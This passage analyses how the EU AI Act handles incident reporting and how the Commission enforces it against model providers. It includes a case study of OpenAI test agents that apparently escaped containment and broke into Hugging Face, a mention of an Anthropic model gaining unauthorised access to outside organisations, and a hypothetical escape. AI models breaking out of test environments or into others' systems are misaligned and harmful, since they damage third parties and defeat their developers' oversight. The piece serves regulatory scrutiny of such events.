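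Because the time limit for reporting starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its models badly may get a later deadline than one that monitors them well. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and customers how to report them.

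The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses are among the best warnings a regulator could get, but the Code does not require separate reports on them. Incident reports cover them only as part of a pattern connected to the incident. If a model escaped from its test environment and an engineer stopped it before it reached anyone else's computers, the AI Office might not hear of it until the next update of the Model Report, if at all.

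A provider that hasn't signed the Code must report incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, but has no fixed deadlines. The Commission could compare the provider's timing with the Code's deadlines, but it couldn't treat missing one as a breach in itself.

### Draft guidance and the reporting template

Providers of high-risk AI systems have a parallel duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents to national authorities (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). In September 2025, the European Commission invited comments on draft guidance about this duty (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft mentions model providers' duty under Article 55 but expressly doesn't deal with it (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025, hosted by an Italian legal website). The Commission does not appear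 to have published a final version by early December 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has made one less urgent.

The Commission published a separate template for providers of systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the list of information in Commitment 9. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Model providers have only the definition, a recital and the Code to determine whether they must report an incident, because the template covers only what a report should contain.

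### When the Commission may intervene

The Commission's powers over model providers have their own triggers, and most of them don't depend on the definition of systemic risk.

| Step | Trigger | Does it depend on systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Not on the wording of the first ground |
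| Evaluation to check compliance (Article 92) | The information the Commission has requested is insufficient | No |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risks (Article 92) | The AI Office decides to investigate, in particular after an alert | Yes, and only for systemic-risk models |
| Request for mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | Yes |
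| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | No |
| Urgent interim measures (implementing regulation) | "Risk of serious damage" and an apparent infringement | No |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement | No |

The first ground for an alert in the European Commission's *Article 90* leaves out the word "systemic", so the panel can probably raise an alert about any general-purpose model. A provider could argue for a narrower reading, because the article's title refers to systemic risks and an alert must name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk". The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, which is a low standard of evidence. But the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", so the panel must be able to describe a particular danger and give facts and reasons for it, rather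 than warn generally that powerful models are dangerous.

If the first ground does cover every general-purpose model, the panel can issue alerts about more models than the Commission can investigate for systemic risk. For example, if a small, cheaply trained model proved excellent at breaking into hospital networks, the panel could issue an alert at once. But under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can investigate systemic risks only in models in the systemic-risk class. The Office would have to either designate the model as part of that class first or evaluate its compliance with the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright, which would examine its hacking ability only indirectly.

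*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to demand the same access for an evaluation as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure on which it runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts, and it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

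Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever this is necessary and appropriate. Summaries often say that a recall requires serious and substantiated concern, but that condition applies only to requests for mitigation measures. Taken literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation measures, but not before it can request withdrawal or recall.

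EU authorities must act proportionately, so the Commission could hardly justify a recall because a company had published a poor summary of its training data. Before recalling a dangerous model, it would normally have to explain why milder measures wouldn't be enough, and an evaluation is the obvious way to show this. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) describes restriction and recall as ways of enforcing the Act's obligations, which suggests that the provider must at least have broken one of those obligations.

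The difference still matters in a dispute. A provider facing a request for mitigation could argue that the risk isn't systemic, perhaps because freely available models pose it too. The uncertainties about "specific" and "Union market" would then come up again. Those arguments would be much less useful to a provider facing a recall for failing to protect its model against theft.

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for any measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

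The implementing regulation adds a power for the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The Commission must first find an infringement, though a first examination is enough. A provider could challenge this power because the Act empowers the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a ban on a model's release appears to go further. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the regulation only allows it to act sooner.

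Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider even if no harm has occurred. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

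A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time while a court case suspends the period.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

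The dates matter for the reporting deadline. The agents got out between 11 and 13 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which cites Reuters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later, on 21 July. Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it.

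It is doubtful that the attack on Hugging Face was a serious incident under any of the Act's four categories. No deaths or injuries are known. Hugging Face is an important platform for AI developers, but it is hard to call it critical infrastructure, and the attack did not disrupt it irreversibly. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, treats the compromise of the company's infrastructure as a disruption, but the AI Act's wording is stricter. The same entry reports that the agents stole no customer data, which weakens any argument based on data protection law. The remaining category is serious harm to property. Repairing compromised systems is expensive, but it is unclear whether the Act counts software and data as property.

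An autonomous attack on another company is plainly a serious cybersecurity breach, so it is easier to conclude that the Code requires a report if the five-day category for such breaches is a separate ground for reporting. OpenAI has signed the Code.

Specialists disagree about whether the AI Act required the incident to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required a report. Hennis has good grounds for doubt on the Act's wording alone, but Herbosch's conclusion is safer for a signatory to follow.

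The break-in was strong evidence of systemic risk. It involved cyber offence and AI acting outside its developer's control, two of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Because the damage seems to have been modest, the event fits the definition of systemic risk better than that of a serious incident.

Sol was already on the market, and the version with fewer safeguards was legally the same model if it came from the same pre-training run. Recital 115 covers harm from a model's development as well as its use, so it doesn't exclude harm from an internal test. As the previous section explained, it is uncertain whether the Act covered the unreleased model, but the AI Office doesn't need to settle that question if Sol contributed at least indirectly to the break-in. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to it.

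The deadline for OpenAI's first report depended on how the break-in was classified. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days from when it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that its models were involved. If it counted only as serious harm to property, OpenAI had 15 days. OpenAI could have known as early as 16 July, if Reuters' sources are right, and it certainly knew by 21 July. The report was therefore due between 21 and 26 July under the five-day deadline, or between 31 July and 5 August under the 15-day deadline.

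Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report. That appears to be the only public account of a filing. It is unclear when OpenAI sent the report or what it contained, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company met the deadline.

Even if OpenAI was late, the Commission would have difficulty fining it. The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August and had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith until then. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI had owed a report in July and still hadn't sent one well into August.

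Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A lobby group for smaller technology companies called Europe's response "silence".

Benifei's complaint is fair as a criticism of the rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke them. The rules don't require a company to tell the AI Office before the public, so a company that publishes a blog post on the day its report is due and sends the report that evening has met the Code's deadline. The larger failure came earlier. For several days OpenAI apparently didn't know what its own agents had done, so it couldn't report it.

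The uncertainty has already affected another case, a security incident known as "RubyGems". In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a breach of the rules, but the article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission could remove much of this doubt by explaining whether a cyberattack is a serious incident in itself.

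### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission played down the change when its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. In an answer on its AI Act help site, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. This approach suits a field where regulators and companies are still working out good practice, but it makes enforcement hard to judge from outside because successful dialogues leave no public record.

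The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists the Code's four risks as examples of large-scale harm and adds a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights". The AI Office may therefore look beyond the four risks, even if a company has limited its EU risk assessment to them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He infers from the requests that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to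 answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Although the requests are titled "Simple request for information", a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report requests about particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the article. The AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. It is unclear whether these were the requests of 24 August or later ones.

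Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes the same step as an investigation of the two companies and notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. "Investigation" is accurate in the everyday sense, but a request for information doesn't open the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. The questions were still well chosen, because the AI Office can ask whether the companies' security and monitoring meet Article 55 without proving that either event was a serious incident. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity and risk mitigation whether or not a serious incident has occurred.

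The Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who put the Office's staff at 145, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter endorsed a target of 100 staff for the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts across the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, still short of that target.

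Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and could start with cyber risks. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Her advice makes sense for such a small staff, and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with it. Political pressure works against this approach. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and most of the providers with systemic-risk models are American.

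The Office now has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, and from a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. People who work with providers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, which the chairs had also recommended. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. The complaint tool for the general public covers AI systems that the Office supervises, so someone who suspects a breach in a model's training or testing, but doesn't work or do business with its provider, may have no dedicated channel.

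The most ambitious plan concerns independent evaluators who would work inside the companies, with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on this "embedded" evaluation. The Office wants to discuss how long evaluators should stay, who should judge their qualifications, and when a company may delay or black out parts of their findings. Its examples of possible access include monitoring systems, incident records and models not released outside the company.

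Evaluators with that kind of access might have noticed the July break-in before Hugging Face did, or at least before OpenAI did. The plan is still only under discussion. The Code requires independent evaluators but not embedded ones. The Commission can demand employee-level access for its own evaluations, but only to examine a particular model for a stated purpose, so a permanent presence in a company would be harder to justify. The Act also probably doesn't cover models that a company never intends to release.

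By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, recall, binding commitment or formal evaluation of a model under these powers, and no qualified alert from the scientific panel had become public. Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. The Commission opened its Digital Services Act case on Grok in January and still hadn't decided it.
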